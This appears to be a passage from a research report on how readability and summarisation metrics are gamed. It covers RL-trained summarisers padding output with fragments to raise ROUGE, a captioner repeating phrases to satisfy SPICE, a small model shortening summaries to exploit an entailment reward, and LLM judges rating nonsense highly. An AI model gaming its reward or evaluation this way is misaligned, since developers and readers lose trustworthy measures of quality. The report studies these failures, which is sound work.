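A competent editor might write: "The committee approved the bridge in March. Before building began, the cost of concrete doubled. The committee has asked the engineers why." This version has 22 words and 34 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.5. The formula rates the broken version as slightly easier to read.

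The Flesch-Kincaid formula wasn't designed for this use. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace it to a 1975 study for the US Navy, which tested 531 personnel on a standard reading test and on 18 passages from training manuals. People had written those passages, mostly without errors. In ordinary prose, long sentences often go with difficult content, so sentence length helps predict difficulty, but shortening the sentences doesn't necessarily make the content easier. The grade also doesn't depend on word order, so a sentence with its words shuffled gets the same grade as the original.

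### Gaming the grade

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how far crude edits could lower the reading grade. They altered between 10% and 100% of the sentences in the output of five text simplification systems, which rewrite text to make it easier to understand. They made six kinds of change, which included inserting a full stop at a random point, adding the word "the", and replacing the longest word with "the". Because the changes were partly random, they repeated each experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

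They also calculated BLEU and SARI. SARI is a simplification metric that compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with the choices in human-written references. These are the results for one system, Dress-Ls, after changes to every sentence:

| Change | Grade (lower is "easier") | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Longest word becomes "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
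| Random full stop | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Making both changes puts a break at a random place in every sentence and removes its longest word, yet the resulting reading grade is that of a child who has barely started school. SARI hardly changed, but BLEU fell by more than a quarter, so checking BLEU as well would reveal tampering on this scale. It would probably miss smaller changes. Adding random full stops to just 10% of the sentences lowered Dress-Ls's grade to 4.54, the best of the five systems, while BLEU fell only from 0.237 to 0.233.

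A system may develop similar behaviour by itself, which is a more realistic worry than a developer scattering full stops on purpose. A simplifier that splits sentences will tend to get a good grade whether or not the splits make sense, and so will one that deletes material. The Hybrid system had a better grade than Dress-Ls before any tampering (4.78), and its sentences averaged 12.4 words, compared with 23.1 in the originals. It never split a sentence, so it must have shortened them by deletion, and its BLEU score was less than half that of Dress-Ls.

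Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting sentence length, syllables per word and the share of split sentences separately, and using them to describe what a system does rather than to rank it. They cite a comparison of 30 metrics in which sentence length and syllable counts each matched human judgements better than the combined reading grade did.

### ORUGA

ORUGA, a program presented in *Optimizing Readability Using Genetic Algorithms* (Martinez-Gil, 2023), optimises a text's reading grade by searching for synonyms that improve the readability formula's result. It leaves the sentence structure alone and does not replace proper names, prepositions or other function words. The search starts with 20 random combinations of replacements, keeps the best, recombines and mutates them, and repeats this for 300 generations.

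ORUGA lowered the reading grade in all 300 runs, which covered ten Wikipedia texts and three sources of synonyms. The median drop was between about 1 and 1.6 grades, depending on the source. A passage about the sea went from 14.06 to 11.85. Its statement that the most abundant solid dissolved in seawater is sodium chloride became "the most abundant solid fade out in brine is Na chloride", and the water cycle became the "H2O cycle". "H2O" has three syllables when read aloud and "water" has two, so the search had probably found an error in the syllable counter as well as a weakness in the formula. In a passage of Austrian history, the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire became its "divorce".

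Martinez-Gil acknowledges that such output needs human supervision, and added two checks in later versions. The second version also minimises the number of words it replaces. It returns a range of solutions in which a better grade always requires more replacements, and the user picks one. For a text about Niagara Falls, five replacements lowered the grade from 10.72 to 10.43, and 13 lowered it to 9.61.

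The third version adds Word Mover's Distance, an estimate of how much the meaning has changed. Each word has a position in a space where words used in similar contexts lie close together, and the measure is the smallest total distance that one text's words must move to match the other's. This penalises wild substitutions, so the replacements are less extreme. But the measure ignores word order, so it doesn't measure whether a synonym fits its sentence. The published example from this version still includes the phrase "big data bring up to data sets" in a sentence about data sets too big for ordinary software. Martinez-Gil calls the results much more reasonable, though the evaluation relies on formulas, replacement counts and distances rather than readers.

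### Do the scores predict ease of reading?

A fairer test of a readability score than random full stops and bad synonyms is whether it measures how much easier a competent rewrite is to read than the original. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, ran this test with 638 adults, 278 of whom spoke English as a second language. The texts were 30 *Guardian* articles that experienced language teachers had simplified using their own judgement rather than a formula.

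Each person read the original version of some paragraphs and the simplified version of others. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes jumped back. About 106 people read each version of each paragraph.

The teachers' simplification helped readers. Native speakers looked at each word for 12 milliseconds less on average, and second-language speakers for 32 milliseconds less. Reading speed rose significantly for 42% of the native speakers and 69% of the second-language speakers. The average sentence also shrank from 20.8 words to 16.9, which by itself would lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 1.5. Shorter sentences and easier reading went together here, but the shorter sentences were a by-product of the teachers writing for readers.

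The researchers then checked whether the passages whose scores improved most also became the easiest to read. They tested 20 scoring methods, including six traditional formulas, two commercial systems used in education, and six large language models asked to assign a school grade. Most of the correlations were low, and many were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The commercial systems did especially badly. The results showed no pattern of improvement from the formulas of the 1940s to the language models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the prompt made little difference. Nothing in the results suggests that general progress in language models fixes the problem, though newer models might do better.

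Most methods, and the traditional formulas in particular, appeared to work better when the researchers compared texts with different content. This suggests that the formulas partly detect topic. An article on monetary policy has longer words than one on a lost dog, but it is also harder for other reasons. Optimising a text means changing the wording while keeping the content, and the formulas are weakest at comparing texts that differ only in wording.

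The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure from the psychology of reading:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ (probability of the word given the words before it)

Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is to come next, based on probabilities from a small language model. A word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance has about 10. The average was 5.01 bits per word in the originals and 4.77 in the simplified texts. Word length and word frequency also did well, so the simple inputs to a readability formula can be more informative than the formula itself.

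Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend wider use of surprisal for assessing readability. Using it as an objective would be riskier. Repetition is often very predictable to a language model, so a program that minimised average surprisal could end up repeating the same sentence.

Readers also need more than reading ease. The researchers note that in several studies of adult native speakers, large differences in reading ease barely affected comprehension scores. Their own study used only news texts, none of them simplified by a program, so the benefit they measured may not carry over to text optimised for a score.

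### Lay summaries of medical research

The BioLaySumm competitions show what happens when developers have to satisfy several scores at once. Each team builds a system that summarises biomedical papers for people without specialist training. The organisers score the summaries automatically on three criteria:

- Relevance, from ROUGE and other measures of similarity to a lay summary written by the paper's authors or by expert editors.
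- Readability, from the Flesch-Kincaid and Dale-Chall formulas, and since 2024 also from a third formula, the Coleman-Liau index, and from LENS, a learned metric for simplification.
- Factuality, since 2024 from AlignScore and SummaC, two models that estimate how well the article supports the summary.

After the first competition, *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2023 Shared Task* (2023) reported that strong performance on all three was "particularly rare". The leaderboards in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task* (Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues, 2024) and *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) give examples. The ROUGE figures are comparable only within the same year.

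| Entry | Overall rank | ROUGE | Flesch-Kincaid grade | AlignScore (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: UIUC_BioNLP | 1 | 48.6 | 11.8 | 80.0 |
| 2024: maverick | 8 | 42.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| 2024: MKGS | 32 | 37.8 | 15.8 | 93.1 |
| 2024: Shallow-Learning | 33 | 42.2 | 10.6 | 57.3 |
| 2025: SUWMIT | 1 | 37.0 | 11.7 | 75.0 |
| 2025: MetinOZU | 5 | 33.0 | 16.5 | 88.1 |
| 2025: CUTN_Bio | 9 | 26.8 | 10.5 | 58.9 |

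MetinOZU had the best factuality scores in its year but one of the worst reading grades, while CUTN_Bio had the best reading grade but a low AlignScore. Copying from the source article probably explains much of this, since a copied sentence is always supported by the article but is also full of technical terms. RainCityNLP, a 2025 team, found that its summaries made of extracted sentences scored higher on factuality than its rewritten ones.

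However, the conflict is weaker than the extreme entries suggest. Flesch-Kincaid grade and AlignScore correlate at about 0.38 across the 2024 leaderboard, excluding one entry with an outlying grade, and at only about 0.13 across the 15 distinct entries of 2025. Many systems did badly on both measures, and the winners in both years combined a fairly low grade with respectable factuality. A drop in factuality that accompanies a lower grade may therefore be avoidable.

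One outlier shows how unreliable a combined score can be. In 2024, a team called KnowLab submitted summaries with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 36.3, which implies sentences of roughly 80 words. The same summaries had the second-best score on the Coleman-Liau index, 11.3, because that index depends mostly on word length.

The organisers rescale each metric so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the results. KnowLab's malfunctioning system came last on Flesch-Kincaid, which left all the other entries between 0.71 and 1. This reduced the influence of reading grade on their ranking to less than a third of what it would have been, so a team could submit text at grade 15 instead of grade 11 and lose very little.

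Scores can also fall when a summary gains something useful. *Background Knowledge Grounding for Readable, Relevant, and Factual Biomedical Lay Summaries* (2023) gave a summariser background knowledge as well as the article. Relevance and readability scores rose but, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, factuality scores did not. A metric that checks a summary against the article cannot verify a true explanation that the article leaves out.

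Gupta and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Shared Task at Biolaysumm2025*, added definitions of medical terms to their summaries. They report better readability and factual consistency, with slightly lower ROUGE and BLEU. On the leaderboard, their entry with definitions had a reading grade of 11.2, compared with 14.6 without them. SummaC rose from 0.509 to 0.537, but AlignScore fell from 0.695 to 0.614, so the two factuality metrics give conflicting results. ROUGE fell from 0.319 to 0.292, although a patient may well need those definitions.

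## Training summarisers and captioners on a metric

A summariser normally starts by learning to imitate people. Given an article and the first few words of a human-written summary, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that the person used. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_ml = −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁, x)

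where x is the article and y* is the human summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, point out two drawbacks. In training the model always continues a person's words, but in use it continues its own, so early mistakes can accumulate. The loss also treats one wording as the only right answer, while ROUGE allows some freedom in phrasing and order. ROUGE was also the score by which researchers compared summarisers, which made it an attractive thing to train on.

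### Training on a score that has no gradient

A neural network learns by calculating how a tiny change in each of its weights would change the loss. This doesn't work directly with ROUGE, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the summary exactly the same, so the score stays constant until a word changes and then jumps.

RL gets round this by working with the average score over all the summaries the model might write. That average depends on the probabilities of the summaries, which change smoothly with the weights. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p,

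gradient of average score = average of [r(y) × gradient of log p(y)]

where r(y) is the score of summary y. A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling a summary, scoring it, and raising its log probability in proportion to the score. It never needs the derivative of ROUGE.

ROUGE is never negative, so this rule alone would push up the probability of almost every sample, good or bad. Subtracting a baseline from the score makes training less noisy. Paulus and colleagues borrowed a method from image captioning called self-critical training, in which the baseline is the score of the model's own "greedy" summary ŷ, the one it writes by always taking the most probable next word. With yˢ for the sampled summary, the loss is

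L_rl = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σₜ log p(yˢₜ | yˢ₁, …, yˢₜ₋₁, x)

Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.40 and the sample 0.45. The first factor is then −0.05, so reducing the loss makes the sampled summary more likely. If the sample scores 0.35 instead, reducing the loss makes it less likely. The same factor applies to every word in the sample. If a sample scores higher than the greedy summary because it names the right person, but also ends in a stray "And", training makes both the name and the "And" more likely.

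### Higher ROUGE, lower readability

Paulus and colleagues tested this on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They trained a model by imitation, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, crowd workers saw the article, the human summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

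| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then RL only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then RL and imitation mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL alone produced the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, so readers did not get more information to make up for the worse prose. The paper's abstract is a little misleading because it gives the RL-only model's ROUGE-1 score, 41.16, and then reports that people found "our model" better, which was true only of the mixed model.

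One test article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The RL-only summary opens with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. It then breaks down into the fragments "Button has out-qualified" and "Lewis Hamilton has", and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

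Most of the words in these fragments also occur in the human summary, which says that Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg. Even "in" and "and" are there. The formula for the F-score shows how little such padding costs. With m matching words and lengths c and r, F = 2m / (c + r). Adding a word raises c by one, and raises m by one if the word matches. If it matches with probability q, the score rises on average whenever

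q > m / (c + r) = F / 2

For a summary with an F-score of 0.40, any word with a better than one-in-five chance of matching the reference is worth adding. A common word like "and" may well meet that threshold in a news summary. ROUGE-L has the same threshold, but the word must also come in the right order. Rewarding matching pairs of words, as Paulus and colleagues did with ROUGE-2, didn't solve the problem. Their summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

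### The mixed loss

The remedy was to keep some imitation in the training:

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which leaves the imitation loss a weight of 0.0016. These weights exaggerate the imbalance, because γ also corrects for a difference in size between the two losses. The RL loss is multiplied by a difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small and changes sign from sample to sample, while the imitation loss always trains the model towards human wording.

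They reasoned that the imitation loss is in effect a language model and so favours natural sentences. People almost never put a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has". If the model gives that full stop more probability, the words that people do write there get less, and L_ml goes up. The imitation loss probably works mainly by keeping the model from starting a fragment. Human summaries contain nothing like ". . In.", so the model can learn little from this loss about what should come after such a fragment.

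Training with the mixed loss lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.29 points and ROUGE-L by 2.18 points compared with RL alone, losing about half of what RL alone had gained. On a second collection of *New York Times* articles, which had shorter summaries, ROUGE-1 was only 0.19 points lower (47.03 against 47.22). Paulus and colleagues report no human ratings for those summaries, so it isn't known whether RL alone had made them less readable.

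The drop in readability under RL alone is much too large to be chance, but the mixed model's 0.28-point lead over imitation is less certain, and the paper gives no margins of error. If the difference between two models' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across articles (an invented figure), a gap of less than about 0.3 over 100 articles could easily be luck. It is safer to conclude that the mixed loss restored the readability lost under RL alone than that training on ROUGE made the summaries easier to read.

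It did not make them accurate either. The mixed model's summary of the Button article consists of complete sentences, but one of them, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", makes no sense.

### Captions trained on SPICE

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) had already run into a similar problem with image captions in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. SPICE, the metric they wanted to optimise, parses a caption into a graph of objects, their properties and the relations between them, and compares it with graphs built from human captions. It seemed a good choice because, according to Liu and colleagues, it was the only metric that correlated strongly with human ratings, and it ranked human captions above machine ones, which the older metrics did not.

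The captioner trained on SPICE wrote long, repetitive captions. For a picture of a fire engine, it described a double decker bus and continued "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street" until it reached the 30-word limit. SPICE does not measure grammar as long as its parser can process the sentence, and repetition evidently lowered the score only slightly.

Liu and colleagues therefore distinguished two requirements for a good metric. It should give high scores to captions that people like, and people should like the captions that get high scores. SPICE met only the first requirement.

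Their training method also assigned credit to individual words more precisely than the self-critical one. For each word, the program sampled several ways of finishing the caption and averaged their scores, so a word's credit depended on what usually followed it. This made training faster and more stable, but it couldn't prevent the bus caption, because the fault was in the reward.

What helped was adding a second metric, CIDEr, which compares the wording of a caption with human captions. They called the equally weighted combination SPIDEr. Three raters then judged each caption for 492 images:

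- Raters found 38% of captions acceptable when the model had learned by imitation alone. For human captions, in a separate sample, the figure was 87%.
- Training on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE and another overlap metric, METEOR, gave significantly better captions than imitation did.
- Training on SPIDEr gave an acceptance rate 4 percentage points higher still, although the model trained on the mixture scored better on every one of the metrics in it.

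Training on a metric therefore improved captions here, but people did not prefer the model with the best scores. Liu and colleagues left the SPICE-only captioner out of this comparison, so the evidence against it comes from published examples, which have obvious faults.

### Translations trained on BLEU

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a milder case, in which RL raised the score but people noticed no difference. BLEU is unreliable for single sentences, so Google's researchers used a variant called GLEU. It counts all the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with the reference, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. GLEU would be easy to exploit. For the storm sentence at the start of this report, the scrambled reference gets 0.50 and the grammatical candidate A only 0.30.

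The researchers combined eight models into one system and compared versions with and without reinforcement learning on English-to-French translation. People rated 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

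The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what readers value. The results don't show which explanation is right. From English to German, RL raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the tuning data but slightly lowered it on the test data, from 24.67 to 24.60 for single models. Because of these doubts, they left RL out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

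The translations didn't become less readable as the RL-only summaries did. One likely reason is that Google's training included an imitation term, which Paulus and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own mixed loss. Training also stopped once the BLEU score on the tuning data levelled off.

### Rewards learned from human ratings

The mixed loss limits the damage from a bad reward. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the reward. They first measured how well existing metrics identified good summaries, using crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The ratings came from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, in which Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had found that automatic metrics could save only 7–13% of the cost of human evaluation without biasing the result.

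For individual summaries, ROUGE-1 correlated with human ratings at only 0.30, and people agreed with 39% of the summaries it scored as good. Böhm and colleagues then used the same ratings to train a small network on top of the language model BERT. The network takes the article and the summary as input and needs no human-written reference. Its scores correlated with ratings of unseen summaries at 0.53, and 56% of the summaries it scored as good were good according to people. They argue that a reward has a narrower task than a metric because it mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones.

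In a system where one part selects sentences from the article and another rephrases them, replacing ROUGE-L with the learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20. Readers preferred the new summaries for 75% of articles and the old ones for 15%. Part of the improvement came from less repetition. Six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the new ones.

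This is encouraging, but the test used only 20 articles and three readers. It also posed fairly little risk to readability, because RL trained only the part of the model that selects sentences. Even a badly flawed reward couldn't have taught the model to write "In. . . And." The part that rephrases sentences still made mistakes. In an article where the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time, the summary said his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, had made the promise.

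In a second test, five readers rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The summaries consisted only of sentences extracted from the articles. A system trained on the learned reward averaged 2.52. One trained on ROUGE averaged 1.66, although its ROUGE-1 score was higher (41.5 against 39.6). Its summaries were about nine words longer, and Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that longer summaries in this range tend to get higher ROUGE scores. The two systems differed in design as well as in reward, so this result is weaker evidence about the reward than the first. Stiennon and colleagues followed the same approach a year later with far more human judgements.

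### Rewards for factual consistency

Another kind of reward targets false statements like the one about Mayweather. It uses an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) rewarded sentences that followed from the human summary. Very short sentences scored misleadingly high because they made few claims that could be wrong, so the researchers multiplied the reward by the summary's length relative to the reference. They also kept the mixed loss to protect readability. In 100 comparisons with another group's imitation-trained system, people found Pasunuru and Bansal's summaries more readable 54 times and the other system's 33 times. The other system used no RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entailment reward.

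Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, checked summaries against the article instead. They worked with one-sentence summaries of BBC news stories and used the classifier's log probability that the article supports the summary as the reward. They expected that this could be exploited in two ways, by copying from the article or by saying very little. To prevent both, they gave each word a second reward for staying close to the original imitation-trained model:

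reward = (1 − α) × entailment reward + α × log(p_original / p_current)

The entailment reward comes only at the end of the summary. The second term serves a similar purpose to the mixed loss but acts on the model's own output, including text that no person would write. If the current model gives a stray "And" a probability of one half and the original model gives it one in a thousand, the penalty for that word is α × log 500, or about 0.62 at α = 0.1.

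Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per system. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

| | Imitation | RL, α = 0.2 | RL, α = 0.1 | BBC's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: supported by the article | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% | – |
| People: supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| People: comprehensible | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
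| People: covers what matters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| People: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 30.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 | – |
| Average length | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 | – |

Here a higher reward did mean a better summary. The model with the looser restraint (α = 0.1) improved on every quality that people judged except comprehensibility, which was already close to the maximum score. ROUGE fell, but it measures similarity to BBC summaries that often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so resembling them less did not make the model's summaries worse.

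The feared side effects were limited in the large model. The average length of copied passages rose only slightly. Omission was more common. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases where the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of an arrest. In 13 it had made a detail vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Even so, readers thought the new summaries covered the important points better.

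The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did exploit the reward by producing summaries about half as long as the references. Leaving out claims that might be wrong raised the entailment score. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can satisfy both parts of the reward, and that a larger original model may also be better at detecting uninformative summaries.

Optimising further against this classifier could do little to remove the best model's remaining errors, because the classifier seems to miss most of them. It approved 94.7% of the model's summaries, while people approved only 56.6%. If the 100 rated summaries were typical, nearly nine in ten of the unsupported ones had passed the classifier. Most of the errors were added names, numbers, places or job titles. One summary called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article, and the classifier may have relied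 on information from outside it.

### What has replaced these methods

Researchers still use the older methods in image captioning. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes the standard practice as imitation followed by self-critical training on a version of CIDEr. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026) uses a mixed loss to train a model that describes changes between aerial or satellite images.

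For large language models, a common choice is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several outputs for the same input and compares each one with the group instead of with a greedy output:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. When the outputs are all about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences that may only be errors in the metric. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one Roit and colleagues used. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does this while training a summariser on topic overlap and length.

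The rewards have changed more than the training methods, and many now measure whether a text is useful for some task. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption if a language model that can't see the image can use the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image, and *CapRL++* (2026) extends this to video. Both papers reject LLM judges as rewards because such judges tend to favour either long or short captions, which captioners then exploit. Repeating "a bus on the street" would not increase the question-answering reward. But a language model can probably also answer questions from a disjointed list of facts, so this reward does little directly to protect readability.

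*Re³Cap* (2026) lists other rewards of this sort, such as whether an image generator can recreate the picture from the caption or whether a search with the caption finds the right picture. It adds that captioners trained with RL still lag behind those trained on examples. According to *VCap* (2026), developers want to rely less on human captions because a reward that treats one as the target is limited by that caption's errors and omissions.

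Programs increasingly read summaries, too. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history by having a second model reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary. An LLM judge scores the reconstruction, and a length penalty discourages summaries that preserve everything. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment for Semantic Job Search* (2025) describes a summariser of job descriptions whose reward comes from another model. The summaries stayed well formed but tended to be in English even when the job description was in another language, probably because the reward model had learned from English descriptions. The reward would not reflect that such a summary is useless to someone who doesn't read English.

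Word overlap has made a modest return as a training reward. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used GRPO to train models to follow general instructions, with BLEU against reference answers as the reward, and calls the results surprisingly effective. It reports that BLEU agreed with human judgements about as often as strong reward models did, though BLEU scores matched the reward models' scores poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can be worded in many ways. Developers still mostly use reward models and written rubrics to train models for general-purpose writing.

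## Language models that rate nonsense as good writing

The captioner trained on SPICE could repeat "a bus on the street" without penalty because that metric ignores grammar. An LLM judge would probably mark such a caption down, but it can still overrate nonsense made of impressive words in roughly grammatical order.

### Heilig's experiments

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's GPT models rate literary nonsense. The fullest account is *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report published in The Star in March 2026. Heilig began with a plain scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He repeatedly asked the models to rate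 the sentences out of 10 for literary quality.

Almost nothing of the scene is left in the most extreme versions. One, which the models rated highly, describes a "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void" ("eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world). Heilig found that the models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features switched on, and that this held from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4.

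A higher rating for a slightly embellished version may be justified, since the original scene is flat and a few good details might improve it. A sound judge's ratings would rise at first and then fall as the added vocabulary crowded out the meaning. The error Heilig describes is in the ratings of the most embellished versions, which should get low ratings but don't. The AFP report gives no scores and no human ratings of the same sentences, so it is hard to tell how large this error is. The work had not yet been peer-reviewed, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

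The problem also occurred outside fiction. When Heilig added nonsense to an argument that GPT was evaluating, the nonsense could make GPT's response more or less favorable. A program that keeps whichever version scores higher would therefore keep only the nonsense that raised the score.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. Later models might also have picked up the phrases from online discussion of his work, so published phrases are no longer a fair test.

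Heilig has also conjectured that GPT-5's literary prose reads as it does because OpenAI optimised it to get high ratings from other models. His ratings experiments don't establish this. A model could both write a certain kind of sentence and rate it highly because of its training data, even if nobody trained it on a judge's scores. Testing the conjecture would require OpenAI's training records, or a controlled experiment that trains one copy of a model on such scores and another copy without them.

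Heilig's more general warning is easier to accept. Companies use AI models to judge one another's work while developing new systems, so a judge's fault could pass from one version to the next. Heilig says he saw this in his tests. A fault that persists from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 fits this explanation, but it would also persist if every version learned from much the same data.

### "Better" and "more creative"

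"Literary quality" is a vague criterion, and a model might take it as a request to reward unusual language. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that changing a single word in such a question can decide whether a judge notices nonsense at all. They studied two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text
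- the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers
- the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference
- for OLMo-2 only, a final model with added RL on tasks that have checkable answers

Before using any of these models as a judge, the researchers tested whether it preferred a story to a copy with the words shuffled. They used 60 short stories and asked which text in each pair was "more creative" or, separately, which was "better". They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged its answer probabilities across the two. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story.

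| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A" whichever text came first, so they chose each text about half the time overall. Zephyr after SFT preferred the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so confusion about the format doesn't explain this preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would favor scrambled text.

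Both base models passed with either wording of the question, so the fault came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The original question contained the error "more better", but the two SFT judges also passed when the researchers corrected the grammar.

The same thing may have happened in Heilig's tests. A GPT model that rates the "eschaton" sentence highly might still answer correctly if asked whether the sentence makes sense. If so, the model can detect the fault, but the request for a literary rating doesn't use that ability. A developer could fix much of the problem by adding a separate question about meaning. This guess extrapolates from small models to much larger ones, and it needs testing.

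Running this check on a judge before relying on it takes little effort, provided that the check uses the exact wording of the real rubric. But a judge that rejects scrambled words can still miss that a story ignores its prompt. When the researchers paired a story with one written for a different prompt, judges asked for the "better" response chose the relevant story only 50–70% of the time. Heilig's sentences are also harder to detect than randomly shuffled words, because they keep much of the grammar.

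### Striking phrases that don't fit

Most bad writing by current models is far less extreme than either test. More often, one showy phrase doesn't belong in an otherwise sensible paragraph. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers read passages of fiction closely and rate individual expressions on three questions:

- Does it make sense on its own? "He tended at cloud finger" does not.
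- Does it make sense in context and flow naturally? A sudden mention of sacrifice may be a perfectly good phrase but fail here because nothing in the passage prepares for it.
- Is it novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original?

They called an expression creative only if all three answers were yes. The main set contained 50 passages from fiction in the *New Yorker* and 50 by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. A smaller follow-up added five passages each by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. In one GPT-5 passage, someone says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Raters marked this phrase as not working in context.

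The study partly tested n-gram novelty, a metric that rewards wording rarely or never found in a huge collection of text. The odds that an expression was rated creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. Even so, in 91% of the ratings given to the rarest quarter of expressions, the rater did not call the expression creative. Raters also found some quite ordinary wording creative, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here".

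Rarer expressions were also less likely to work in context when a model wrote them. Each standard deviation of rarity lowered the odds that an expression worked by about 16% in OLMo's passages and by about 38% in those of OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. In the human-written passages, rarity made no measurable difference. Optimising these models for novelty would therefore push them towards the wording they are most likely to get wrong.

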